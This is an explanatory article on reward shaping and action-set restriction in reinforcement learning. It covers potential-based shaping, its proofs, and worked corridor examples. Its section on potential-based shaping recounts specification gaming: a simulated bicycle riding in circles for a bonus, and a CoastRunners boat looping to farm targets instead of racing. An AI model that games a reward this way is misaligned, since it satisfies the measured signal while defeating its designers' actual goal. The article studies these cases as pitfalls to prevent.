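# Reward shaping and action-set restriction in reinforcement learning for long tasks

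## Why long tasks are hard to learn, and what a designer can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions and shifts towards those that have earned more reward, without being shown the right one. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and chess, to control robots that handle objects and, more recently, to improve language models after their first training on text. Many such tasks are long. The agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions, and the reward that separates success from failure may arrive only at the end.

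A designer, the person or program that sets up the training, can add extra rewards along the way (reward shaping) or take away some of the agent's actions (action-set restriction). Both methods are easy to code, but they can change what the agent finally learns to do, which is why they need a theory.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states s, a set A(s) of actions available in each state, the probability of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in s, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. In a maze, the state can be just the agent's current cell, because the route it took there doesn't affect what happens next. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon is the number of decisions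 over which rewards count.

The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 favours short routes to a reward, but it also limits how far ahead the agent looks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a task lasting about T steps. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to 20 steps, and it shrinks a reward 1,000 steps away to about 5 × 10⁻²³ of its size. Long tasks therefore need a γ very close to 1.

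Two further quantities do most of the work in learning. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value, over s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′))

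An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the state it leads to. An agent that knew every Q-value could act optimally by always picking the action with the largest one.

A small corridor shows what they look like. It has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right; moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 4 pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step pays nothing, and γ is 0.95. The optimal Q-values are:

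| Cell | Moving right | Moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8574 | 0.8145 |
| 1 | 0.9025 | 0.8145 |
| 2 | 0.9500 | 0.8574 |
| 3 | 1.0000 | 0.9025 |

Moving right has a higher value than moving left in every cell, though in cell 0 the difference is only 0.043. The size of the difference depends on the discount γ. With γ = 1, every entry would be 1, because an agent that moves left can always come back and collect the reward later. With γ = 0, only the last move would have any value.

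### Two ways of learning

Value-based methods estimate the Q-values and derive the policy from them. The best-known is Q-learning, which updates its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ × largest Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just observed and what it expected, and the step size η sets how much of that difference each update corrects. While learning, the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but occasionally takes a random one to keep gathering information about the alternatives.

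Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself, typically a neural network whose parameters determine the action probabilities. The earliest, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and then moves the parameters in the direction

G × (∇ log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + …)

where each ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the chosen action more likely. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the update raises the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers it for actions that led to low ones. Many later algorithms replace G with the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

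Neither agent learns anything while every reward is zero, however many steps it takes. If the Q-table starts at zero, the bracket in the Q-learning rule is 0 + γ × 0 − 0, so the table doesn't change. In REINFORCE, G is zero, so the update is zero too.

### Finding the reward

A sparse reward is a task reward that is zero on almost every step. This hardly matters in the corridor, where an agent that moves at random reaches cell 4 after 20 steps on average. It matters much more in a combination lock with ten positions and four actions at each. One action is correct and moves the agent to the next position, while the other three send it back to the start. The tenth correct choice in a row opens the lock and gives a reward of 1.

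Write E(n) for the average number of random steps needed to make n correct choices in a row. To get there, the agent must first make n − 1 correct choices, which takes E(n − 1) steps, and then take one more step. With probability 3/4 that step is wrong and the whole effort starts again:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (3/4) E(n), so E(n) = 4 (E(n − 1) + 1)

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 4, 20, 84 and so on, or 4(4ⁿ − 1)/3 in general. A lock with ten positions takes an average of 4(4¹⁰ − 1)/3 = 1,398,100 steps. Each extra position multiplies this average by about four, so a lock with twenty positions would take about 1.47 trillion steps.

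Theorists use locks of this kind as a standard hard case. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyses a version with one good and one bad action, where the bad action ends the episode, and shows that choosing actions uniformly at random takes on the order of 2ᴴ episodes for a horizon of H. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses ten actions and a horizon of 100, so random play earns the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

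However, the wait is exponential because the agent searches blindly, not because the lock is especially hard. An agent that can see its position and remembers which choices sent it back makes at most three wrong choices at each position. A failed run that ends at the nth position takes n steps, so the failed runs take at most 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165 steps in total, and the run that opens the lock takes ten more. The transitions therefore contain all the information needed to open the lock within 175 steps, but the task reward includes none of it.

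The information the agent receives matters as much. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained two agents on a ten-position lock with two actions and a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal. Both used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the Q-table. The agent that received its current position mastered the lock within 30,000 steps, while the one that received only the list of its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. Random play would open a lock of that size about once every 2,046 steps, so the combination's length alone cannot explain the failure. The second agent had to treat every history as a different situation, even when the histories ended at the same position.

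### Giving credit for it

After an agent first succeeds by chance, it must still work out which of its earlier actions caused the success. This problem is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome from a limited amount of experience. The survey distinguishes it from exploration with the example of an agent that must pick up a key, open a door with it and collect a reward behind the door. Exploration has to produce the first successful episode, possibly by luck, and credit assignment then has to identify from that episode that picking up the key mattered.

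Q-learning learns slowly from a distant reward. In the corridor example, suppose the table starts with all zeros, the step size is 1 and the agent happens to walk straight to the goal every time. The first episode changes only the entry for moving right in cell 3. The second changes the entry for cell 2, and no value reaches cell 0 until the fourth. In a corridor 1,000 moves long, the same agent would need to walk straight to the goal 1,000 times before its first move had a higher estimated value than standing still.

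REINFORCE can update the first action after a single episode, but it gives every action in the episode the same weight. If an agent succeeds after 1,000 actions, of which 50 mattered, the update makes the other 950 more likely too. The agent can tell the useful actions from the rest only by averaging over many episodes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists noisy gradient estimates and slow convergence as REINFORCE's main weaknesses, particularly when rewards are sparse or delayed.

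A reward can be hard to obtain, or it can merely come late, and Pignatelli and colleagues say the literature often confuses the two. The lock almost never gives a reward. A game that always ends in a score after a thousand moves gives the agent plenty of feedback, but the agent still has to work out which moves led to the score. Many methods credit whatever happened shortly before the reward, which goes wrong when the decisive action came early and the rest was routine. The survey also cites several studies in which widely used algorithms failed to learn reliably from a few isolated successes. How high the success rate must be before an agent starts to improve is, according to the survey, an open question.

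### The two interventions

Reward shaping trains the agent on R + F instead of the task reward R, without changing the states, actions or transitions. The extra reward F may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The designer still judges the finished agent by R alone. F might give a small reward for each new position in the lock, or a reward for moving right in the corridor.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a policy that is best for R + F is also best for R, and whether R + F is easier to learn from. Theory gives firm answers to the first question for certain forms of F, but much more limited answers to the second. A poorly chosen F can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch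 it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in a score assigned to each state, prevents this under conditions described in the next section.

Other methods change the reward signal but are not shaping in this sense. A designer can replace R, for example with a model trained on human judgements of a language model's answers. A guarantee about R + F then no longer applies. A designer can also redistribute R over time. For example, a reward of 0.25 for each of the four moves of a direct walk down the corridor, instead of 1 at the end, gives the same undiscounted total but starts earlier. Bahrpeyma treats both methods separately from shaping because any guarantee for them needs its own proof.

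Action-set restriction leaves the reward unchanged and replaces A(s) with a smaller set. In practice the designer often supplies an action mask, a list of the actions allowed in each state, and every other action gets probability zero. Restriction can never raise the best achievable return, since every policy that remains was already available, and it lowers that return if it removes an action the agent needed. In the corridor, removing "left" loses nothing and lets random play reach the goal in 4 steps instead of 20, but the goal becomes unreachable if "right" is removed in cell 2.

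In theory, removing an action is the same as giving it a reward of minus infinity. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that play chess, makes this link explicit by applying a fixed penalty to any action outside the mask, which is the set of allowed actions. A finite penalty only discourages such actions, but as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives them zero probability, just as a hard mask does.

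The equivalence holds for the best policy but not for an agent that is still learning, because it discovers a penalty only by trying the action. The lock has 30 wrong choices, three at each position. An agent that learns from penalties may have to make all 30, even if it never repeats a mistake, while an agent whose mask removes them makes none. Most real tasks have far too many states for an agent to try everything once, so it has to generalise from the penalties it has received to situations it has not seen.

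The penalty for an invalid action also has to be finite. Policy-gradient agents normally give every available action at least a small probability, so with an infinite penalty, every policy they can represent would have an expected return of minus infinity, and no update could improve it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masking with penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1 per invalid action.

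### Three purposes

Most research on shaping aims to speed up learning. The agent and the designer share one task reward, and the designer wants the agent to learn the same best policy in fewer steps. An intervention succeeds if the agent performs as well as it would have without help and reaches that level sooner.

A designer may also want to steer an agent whose reward differs from the designer's own. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) studies this case, using the economic term "principal" for the designer. The agent maximises its own reward plus any bonus the principal offers, and the principal has a limited budget for bonuses. For example, a principal might gain if the agent in the corridor stays in cell 0. Walking to cell 4 is worth 0.857 to the agent, so the principal must offer a bonus of slightly more than 0.043 per step, forever, to keep it in cell 0. A bonus that left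 the agent's best policy unchanged would waste the principal's budget.

The third purpose is to prevent unwanted behaviour. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, limits the range of actions open to a moving agent so that it avoids obstacles. Learning speed is secondary here, and a collision along the way is unacceptable even if the final return is high. The choice between penalising an action and removing it therefore matters most in this setting. A penalty allows violations until the agent has learned to avoid them, whereas a mask that correctly identifies the dangerous actions blocks them from the start of training.

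## Potential-based shaping: extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus is useful only if the agent still learns to do the task, and early experiments showed how easily a bonus can prevent this. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

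*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer robot that had the same problem. It kept touching the ball instead of trying to win.

A later case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress in the race. The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to keep hitting them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That fits what the designers wanted, but the game score was the agent's only reward, not an addition to another one. The designers had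 assumed that a high score meant a good race. Shaping theory compares R + F with R, so it could have helped here only if someone had first written down an R for finishing the race.

### Closing the loop in the corridor

The five-cell corridor can reproduce the bicycle's behaviour. Suppose every step towards cell 4 earns a bonus of 0.25 and steps back carry no penalty. An agent in cell 2 that walks to the goal gets 0.25 now and 1.25 one step later, which is worth 0.25 + 0.95 × 1.25 ≈ 1.44. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever gets 0.25 on every other step, which is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 2.56. This is higher, so the best policy for R + F never reaches the goal.

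A bigger reward at the goal would fix the problem in this corridor, but not in general. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an undiscounted example in which every step gives a reward of −1, a step forward adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. Going forward and back earns a net 1, so an agent that repeats this enough times will earn more than 100, or any other finite reward at the goal.

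The obvious repair is to charge the agent for going back. With discounting, the charge has to be slightly different from the bonus, because it arrives a step later. Ng and colleagues get the amounts right by giving each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and paying the discounted change:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ(s) = s/4 in cells 0 to 3, and let Φ be 0 at the goal. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 now pays 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.2125, and moving back costs 0.275. The endless loop from cell 2 collects a total shaping reward of

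(0.2125 − 0.95 × 0.275)/(1 − 0.95²) = −0.5

Walking to the goal earns a bonus of 0.2125 on the step into cell 3 and 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 on the step into cell 4. The discounted total is 0.2125 − 0.95 × 0.75 = −0.5, the same as for looping, so the bonus no longer favours looping. With the task reward included, finishing is worth 0.45 and looping −0.5, and the gap of 0.95 is the same as without the bonus.

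Shaping subtracts 0.75 at the goal, but the task reward of 1 arrives on the same step, leaving a net reward of 0.25. A direct walk from cell 0 therefore gives rewards of 0.2375, 0.225, 0.2125 and 0.25, so the agent receives a positive reward from its first move. A Q-learning agent that starts with a table of zeros and uses a step size of 1 prefers "right" in all four cells after one such walk. Without shaping, it needed four walks before cell 0 had a nonzero value.

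### Why the ranking of policies survives

Nothing in this result depends on the corridor. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which makes this a telescoping sum. For example, the agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it enters s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so the last term vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the last term vanishes if the final state has potential zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it was in s₀ before it chose anything.

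The same sum, started from a state s with a first action a, gives the action values of the shaped task. For every policy,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number from every action in a state, so the order of the actions stays the same. This is policy invariance: the policies that are best for R + F are exactly those that are best for R. In the corridor:

| Cell | Φ | Right, R only | Left, R only | Right, R + F | Left, R + F |
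|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8574 | 0.8145 | 0.8574 | 0.8145 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.9025 | 0.8145 | 0.6525 | 0.5645 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9500 | 0.8574 | 0.4500 | 0.3574 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0000 | 0.9025 | 0.2500 | 0.1525 |

Klassen also gives an algebraic proof that doesn't use trajectories. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right. This gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ as its solution. Klassen adds that the identity holds for bad policies as well as optimal ones, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best return in the shaped task also falls 0.01 short in the original.

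Individual steps in a loop can still earn shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma points out in correcting the common claim that a cycle generates none. The agent receives 0.2125 every time it moves from cell 2 to cell 3, but no agent can raise its total return by repeating the loop.

The proof also requires the γ in F to be the γ the agent learns with. Suppose a programmer leaves γ out, so that the extra reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and makes the potentials ten times larger, so that Φ(s) = 2.5s. Each step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns a reward of 2.5, and each step back brings a penalty of 2.5, but the penalty comes a step later and is discounted more. The loop now has a return of about 1.28, while finishing has a return of 2.5 + 0.95 × (1 − 7.5) ≈ −3.68, so the agent circles again. With the correct γ, the same large potentials leave the best policy unchanged.

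The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the invariance result to work by Porteus in 1975 and credit Ng and colleagues with proving it again and adding a partial converse.

### What the converse says

Conversely, if a bonus F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then adding it changes the best policy in some task with the same states and actions.

The argument is simplest without discounting. If F is not a difference of potentials, two routes from some state to the end of the episode must collect different total bonuses, say 3 and 1. A task reward could then give 1 to the route with the smaller bonus and 0 to the other. The route with the smaller bonus is better for the task, but the agent takes the other because its total with bonuses is 3 rather than 2.

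So every bonus outside the potential form fails in some environment, but not necessarily in the designer's. In the corridor, "right" remains the best action in every cell as long as the plain bonus for each step towards the goal is below about 0.114. With a bonus of 0.1, looping from cell 2 is worth 1.03 and finishing is worth 1.15. But if the reward for reaching the goal is 0.5 instead of 1, the limit falls to about 0.057, and the same bonus of 0.1 makes the agent loop instead of finishing.

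The proof relies on being able to choose any environment. The course notes *Inverse RL* state explicitly that the potential form is the only safe one if the transition probabilities can be anything. *Reward Shaping* mentions a similar converse that Jenner and colleagues proved in 2022 under weaker assumptions about the transitions. When the designer knows more about the environment, bonuses without the potential form can also be safe.

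The limit of 0.114 on such a bonus came from comparing the values of moving left and right in every cell, and anyone who can do that already knows the best policy. A designer who needs the agent to discover the transitions can't make this comparison. The main advantage of the potential form is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

### Where episodes end

The proof left a term γᴺΦ(s_N) that must vanish, or at least not depend on the agent's actions. This condition is easy to violate when episodes can end in several states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that Ng and colleagues had dealt with shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state but had left the goal state's potential unspecified, which affects the reward for the step into the goal.

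In Grześ's example, one exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent compares γ × 1,000 for the first exit with 100 + γ × 10 for the second, so it picks the first exit for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

More moderate numbers produce the same reversal in the corridor. Turn cell 0 into a second exit that pays 0.5, keep the reward of 1 at cell 4, and start the agent in cell 2. The right exit is clearly better. Now suppose the designer has guessed wrong and assigned a potential of 1 to cells 0 and 1, 0.2 to cells 3 and 4, and 0 to cell 2. The values of walking directly to each exit are:

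| Treatment of the last step | Left exit | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.475 | 0.950 |
| Exits keep their potentials | 1.378 | 1.131 |
| No shaping reward on the last step | 1.425 | 1.140 |
| Exits have potential 0 | 0.475 | 0.950 |

If the exits keep their potentials, the agent goes left. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last step, a remedy Grześ had suggested in earlier work, doesn't help, because the agent still receives 0.95 × 1 for entering cell 1 and no later step subtracts it. Setting the potential of both exits to zero works because the step out of cell 1 then subtracts the full 1. The potentials still contain the designer's bad guess, but it no longer affects which policy is best.

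Many training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Under Grześ's condition, the state where the episode stops counts as terminal, so its potential must be zero on that occasion. The usual potential still applies when the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another episode. Some learners, however, add their own estimate of the last state's value when they cut an episode short. In the shaped task, that estimate already contains −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term, so these learners should keep the usual potential for the last state.

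How much damage does a forgotten terminal potential do? Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, found that it does none in tasks with a goal, provided the comparison is between policies that reach the goal before the time limit. All of them finish in the goal, so the leftover is the same for all. For other tasks they proved that a long enough time limit protects the best policy, since γᴺ becomes too small to matter. The limit must exceed

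log_γ [(value of best policy − value of second-best policy) / (largest potential + largest reward/(1 − γ))]

This bound is conservative. In the original corridor, "always right" is the only deterministic policy that reaches the goal from cell 0, so its return is 0.857 higher than that of any other. With a largest potential of 0.75 and a largest reward of 1, the formula gives a limit above 62 steps, though four would be enough. Setting the terminal potential to zero takes one line of code and makes the calculation unnecessary.

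The same care is needed when several agents learn together. With it, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Grześ discusses a game in which two agents each earn 10 if they coordinate, lose 10 if they fail, and can settle for a safe 9. If the failed outcome keeps a potential of 30, then without discounting it is worth 20 to each agent, which makes it the best result in the game.

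### Shaping as a starting estimate

Potential-based shaping affects a Q-learning agent during training in the same way as adding the potential to its initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward and starts with a table Q₀. The other receives only the task reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, every update changes the two tables by the same amount.

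A single step in the corridor shows why. Both agents move from cell 2 to cell 3, which pays no task reward. The shaped agent's table starts at zero and it receives a shaping reward of 0.2125, so its error is 0.2125. The unshaped agent's table starts with 0.5 in cell 2 and 0.75 in cell 3, so its error is 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.5, which is also 0.2125. The proof then proceeds by induction. If all earlier updates were equal, the tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), so the next errors are equal too.

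The two agents also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. This is true of agents that always take the action with the highest Q-value, agents that occasionally take a random action instead, and agents that use the standard softmax rule, which makes an action's probability rise exponentially with its Q-value. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora therefore advises adding the potential to the initial Q-table and leaving the rewards unchanged.

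This also makes Grześ's condition easy to remember. Q-learning gives a terminal state a value of zero because nothing happens after it. The initial Q-table has no entry for that state in which to store a potential, so the two agents can match only if the terminal potential is zero.

The equivalence between shaping and initialisation holds in fewer cases than the invariance theorem. Wiewiora extends it to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action actually taken next, and to other methods that learn from step-to-step differences in value. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the values. A designer can enter any starting values directly into a table, but a network has to be trained to reproduce them, and a later update for one state can change its estimates for many others. Wiewiora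 suggested that shaping rewards might keep an advantage over initialisation in continuous state spaces because the potential can be any function of the state, even one the agent's representation could not express.

Policy-gradient agents have no Q-table to initialise, but shaping can reduce the noise in their gradient estimates. In a version of REINFORCE that weights each action by G(t), the return from that step onwards, shaping replaces G(t) with G(t) − Φ(s_t). Canonaco and colleagues point out that this is the same as subtracting a baseline, a standard way to reduce this noise. The average update stays the same because Φ(s_t) does not depend on the action, and a potential close to the true value makes individual updates less erratic.

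Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) does not change. An agent with perfect advantage estimates would therefore gain nothing from the bonus. Any benefit must come from reducing errors in an agent's estimates or from changing the data it collects.

### Advice about particular actions

A potential over states can express "cell 3 is promising" but not "turn right here". Bahrpeyma traces the extension to actions to another 2003 paper by Wiewiora and colleagues. Its look-ahead version gives each state-action pair a potential and pays

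F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but the result is Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the subtracted number now differs between actions. An agent that picks the largest Q′ can go wrong precisely because the advice was good. Give every "right" in the corridor a potential of 0.5 and every "left" a potential of 0. In cell 2 the shaped values are 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 for right and 0.857 for left, so the agent turns left.

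The cure is to add the potential back when choosing, both for the action the agent takes now and for a′ in the update:

choose the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

This restores the original ranking once the values have been learned. At the start, when Q′ is zero everywhere, the rule follows the advice, so the agent turns right from its first step. Bahrpeyma stresses that this kind of advice is sound only if it also affects how the agent chooses actions. Changing the reward without changing the selection rule loses the guarantee.

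The potentials described so far stay fixed during training. Many current methods change them as the agent learns, which requires a further condition on how successive potentials are paired.

### What invariance does not promise

None of these results guarantees faster learning. Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for a potential of random numbers as much as for a well-informed one. Slides from a 2024 Brown University course give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where the only task reward is a penalty for crashing. A potential that falls as the pole tilts gives the agent early evidence that tilting is bad, while an unshaped agent has to wait until the crash penalty propagates back through its value estimates. According to the same slides, a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration.

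Because potentials act like starting estimates, their overall level affects learning. If every cell of the corridor except the goal has a potential of 1, shaping subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each step that doesn't reach the goal. An agent in cell 0 that tries "left" first then lowers its estimate for "left" below zero. Its estimate for "right" is still zero, so it tries "right" next. If the potential of those cells is −1 instead, shaping adds 0.05 for each such step. The agent that tried "left" first then prefers it to "right" and keeps bumping into the wall until a random action moves it. The optimal policy is the same in both cases.

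Overestimating values is therefore generally safer than underestimating them. Wiewiora cites earlier results that, in deterministic tasks, an agent with optimistic initial values finds a goal in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, while initial values that are too low can make the search exponential. Grześ reports that shaping preserves the guarantees of R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and treats unfamiliar states as highly rewarding, if the potential is never below the best achievable value.

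But too much optimism in the wrong place slows learning. Suppose cell 0 has a potential of 10, all other cells have 0, and the step size is 0.1. In Wiewiora's unshaped agent, the value of "left" in cell 0 starts at 10. While it remains the highest value in the cell, each move left lowers it by only 0.5%. It would take about 460 such moves to bring the value down to 1.

Good guidance from a potential also wears off, because it can steer the agent towards a goal only while the agent's value estimates are still changing. Until the agent finds the goal, it has seen no task reward, and in the part of the corridor it knows, every way of behaving has the same long-run shaping return, −Φ(s₀). If its estimates settle before it reaches cell 4, they settle at −Φ(s) for both moves, and the agent no longer prefers to go right. The plain bonus for forward steps keeps its effect even after the estimates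 settle, which is also why it can trap the agent in a loop.

Stopping training early is also risky, because the theorem is about how finished policies rank, not what the agent learns along the way. Suppose the corridor's potential is reversed, so that Φ(s) = −s/4 with 0 at the goal, and an agent with a table of zeros and a step size of 1 walks straight to the goal in cell 4. Its table now holds −0.2375, −0.225 and −0.2125 for moving right in cells 0, 1 and 2, and zeros for moving left. If training stops there, an agent starting in cell 0 will press against the left wall forever, for a return of 0 instead of 0.857.

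## Extra rewards that change during training

A fixed potential reflects only what the designer knew before training began. As the agent trains, its value estimates improve, most states become familiar, and it no longer needs the hints that helped at the start. Designers therefore often change the extra reward during training. They derive the potential from the agent's value estimates, give smaller bonuses for familiar states, or phase the bonus out.

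Bahrpeyma counts an extra reward as changing only if the rule for computing it changes. A potential that depends on the agent's current step in a plan takes new values as the agent moves through the plan, but the rule stays the same. The theory of fixed potentials covers this case once the state includes the plan step.

### Matching each arrival with a departure

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to keep the best policy unchanged while the potential changes. If Φ_k is the potential in use at step k, the extra reward is

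F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The discounted sum over an episode is

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ_N(s_N) − Φ₀(s₀)

The terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential. Revisions to the potential can come from any source, but they must not occur between the agent's arrival in a state and its next departure, and the potentials must stay bounded. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, note that the original proof doesn't cover tasks that end. These tasks again need a terminal potential that the agent cannot influence, normally zero.

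The cancellation is easy to break when an agent learns from stored experience. Deep Q-learning agents keep a buffer of past steps and train on them many times. Suppose the corridor agent stored some steps while cell 3 had a potential of 0.75, and the potential of cell 3 then rose to 1. Cell 2 stays at 0.5 and the goal at 0. A program might refresh the arrival term of each stored step and leave the departure term as recorded:

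| Potentials used for the stored steps | Reward, cell 2 to 3 | Reward, cell 3 to 2 | Value of looping from cell 2 | Value of walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 0.2125 | −0.275 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| New on arrival, old on departure | 0.45 | −0.275 | 1.94 | 0.69 |
| Both new | 0.45 | −0.525 | −0.50 | 0.45 |

In the middle row, the agent gains 0.95 × 1 for entering cell 3 but loses only 0.75 for leaving it. Each visit therefore gives a net gain, so the endless loop becomes the best policy again.

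Saving both original potentials with each step preserves the reward the agent received. However, as Bahrpeyma points out, a training batch then mixes steps from many versions of the potential. If the buffer holds an old backward step from cell 3 and newer forward steps, the agent learns from rewards of 0.45 and −0.275, the same as in the middle row. Recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids this, but every revision then gives the agent a new shaped task, and its value estimates have to adjust. A designer can also revise the potential only occasionally and empty the buffer each time, but this wastes data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options.

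### The agent's own estimate as the potential

Ng and colleagues had suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential, but a designer who knew those values would have little left to teach the agent. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate instead:

Φ(s) = η × (largest current Q(s, a))

The constant η sets the strength of the shaping. Both terms of F use the same current estimates, so stored steps cause no mismatch between them. But the agent now learns these estimates from a reward that depends on them, so it isn't obvious that they will converge.

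For exact updates of a Q-table, Adamczyk and colleagues proved that they do settle if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). If V₀ is the optimal value without shaping, the potential converges to ηV₀/(1 + η) and the action values to

Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) − ηV₀(s)/(1 + η)

As with a fixed potential, the best action stays the same. But the permitted range is narrow, with an upper limit of 0.026 for γ = 0.95 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

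The best experimental results came from values of η outside this range. Adamczyk and colleagues added the method to deep Q-learning on 40 Atari games and trained for 10 million steps, with five runs for each of six nonzero values of η. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and by more than 100% in five, and fell in six. These counts overstate what a designer should expect from a single setting, because the best of the six was chosen after the runs. Across all games, the median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance, and the best overall η was about 2. The proof does not cover an η of 2 for any discount factor, because its upper limit on η never exceeds 1.

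Some of the Atari agents' improvement may come from larger updates rather than from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simple learner that estimates only state values, this shaping is the same as dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate triples. The equivalence is less exact for the Atari agents.

### A constant that should not matter

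Adding the same constant to every nonterminal potential can change how the agent explores, as in the example of the corridor agent that kept bumping into the wall, but it cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which constant helps.

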